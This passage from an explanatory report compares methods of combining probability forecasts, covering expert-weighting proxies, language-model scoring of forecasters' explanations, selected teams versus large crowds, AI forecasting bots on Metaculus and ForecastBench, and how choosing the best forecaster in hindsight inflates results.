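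### Proxies for a missing record

New groups have no record at all, but they may have other signs of who is careful or well informed. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, compared 21 ways of combining probabilities, most of them using such signs as weights. They gave more weight to people who

- wrote longer comments, as a measure of engagement,
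- gave more distinct reasons for their estimates,
- changed their estimates more after a discussion,
- stated narrower ranges around their best estimates, or
- did better in a quiz on relevant knowledge.

The University of Melbourne team used three data sets. In one, 25 people estimated whether 25 published findings from the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The other two came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. One covers 155 events and 150 people, and the other 304 events and 4,844 people. The researchers could test every method only on the first data set.

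The choice of weights made little difference. The average Brier score (the mean squared error of probability forecasts) ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 across the methods on the first data set, from 0.09 to 0.10 on the second and from 0.06 to 0.08 on the third. Most methods beat the plain average, but Hanea and colleagues consider none of the differences significant. Weights based on reasons had relatively poor Brier scores, perhaps because the participants discussed the findings face to face and didn't write down all their reasons. Weighting by willingness to revise was the best method at separating findings that held up from those that didn't, but among the worst on the other measures. Weighting by narrow ranges looked more promising, since four of the five methods with the best Brier scores used it in some form.

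The most consistent method took the unweighted average and pushed it away from 50%, so that in the first data set an average of 70% became about 94%. This works when the average is usually on the right side of 50%, as it was at least 84% of the time here. However, the researchers chose the size of the push to suit each data set, which gave the method an advantage it wouldn't have on new questions.

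A much larger study found that people's reasons revealed more about their accuracy. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had a language model score more than 55,000 written explanations from the same tournament for 60 patterns, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. It predicted the accuracy of single forecasts better than the forecaster's accuracy in the previous year did, but the previous year's accuracy better predicted a forecaster's overall skill.

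The scores identified weak forecasters more reliably than they distinguished the very best, so they are better suited to excluding people from an average than to choosing a representative. Karvetski and colleagues also found that the scores could improve the crowd's combined forecast. Human raters did less well, and their ratings correlated at 0.62 with a measure of the explanation's length, although length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of single forecasts. A committee that weights members by how thorough they sound may therefore be rewarding length rather than accuracy.

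### Selected teams and single forecasters in contests

The same tournament produced early evidence for small groups. Overcoming Bias' *Wanted* reports that on one of the competing teams, a few dozen of the thousands of participants supplied most of the value. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared opinion polls with prediction markets, in which people trade on the outcomes of events, and found that small elite crowds beat larger, less skilled ones in both. Polls and markets were equally good at identifying the elite forecasters.

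Recent results from the forecasting platform Metaculus also suggest that a selected group can outperform a larger pool. Its Community Prediction combines forecasts from everyone on the site, while its Pro Forecasters are a selected group of professionals. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes AI systems as approaching the Community Prediction in May 2026 but still far behind the Pros, which implies that the Pros were well ahead of the Community Prediction. Selection may not be the only reason, since professionals might also spend more time on each question.

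Metaculus also pools AI forecasters, and selection made a large difference. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of these bots with a team of ten Pros. The ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the Pros, a statistical tie, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. The bot team had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, Metaculus formed the team from the bots that finished the season in the top ten. If it chose the summer team in the same way, some of that team's lead over the full pool comes from hindsight, because nobody could have picked exactly those bots beforehand.

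Hindsight is a bigger problem for the strongest recent result in favour of a single forecaster. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that the best AI model in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat every pool the researchers tried. These included the three best models, all 20 models, all the human evaluators, and the best human combined with the best model. The paper concludes that selecting the best model is better than averaging or voting. But the researchers apparently used the tournament's own results to identify that model, so they were comparing the pools with a forecaster chosen in hindsight.

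ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems had probably drawn level by July 2026. A reader of the institute's earlier post *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. If the best systems have drawn level, a single forecaster can match a selected pool.

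Beating a market is harder. *The copier line* examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench who saw a market price, which combines many traders' views, before forecasting. Of these, 442 would have scored better by copying the price, and none demonstrably beat it.

Naming the individual in advance avoids choosing that person in hindsight. Metaculus (2026) is running such a contest in its fall cup, where the Community Prediction competes against the guest forecaster Kiko Llaneras until 1 January 2027. The prize pool of $5,000 will grow by $2,500 if the community wins.
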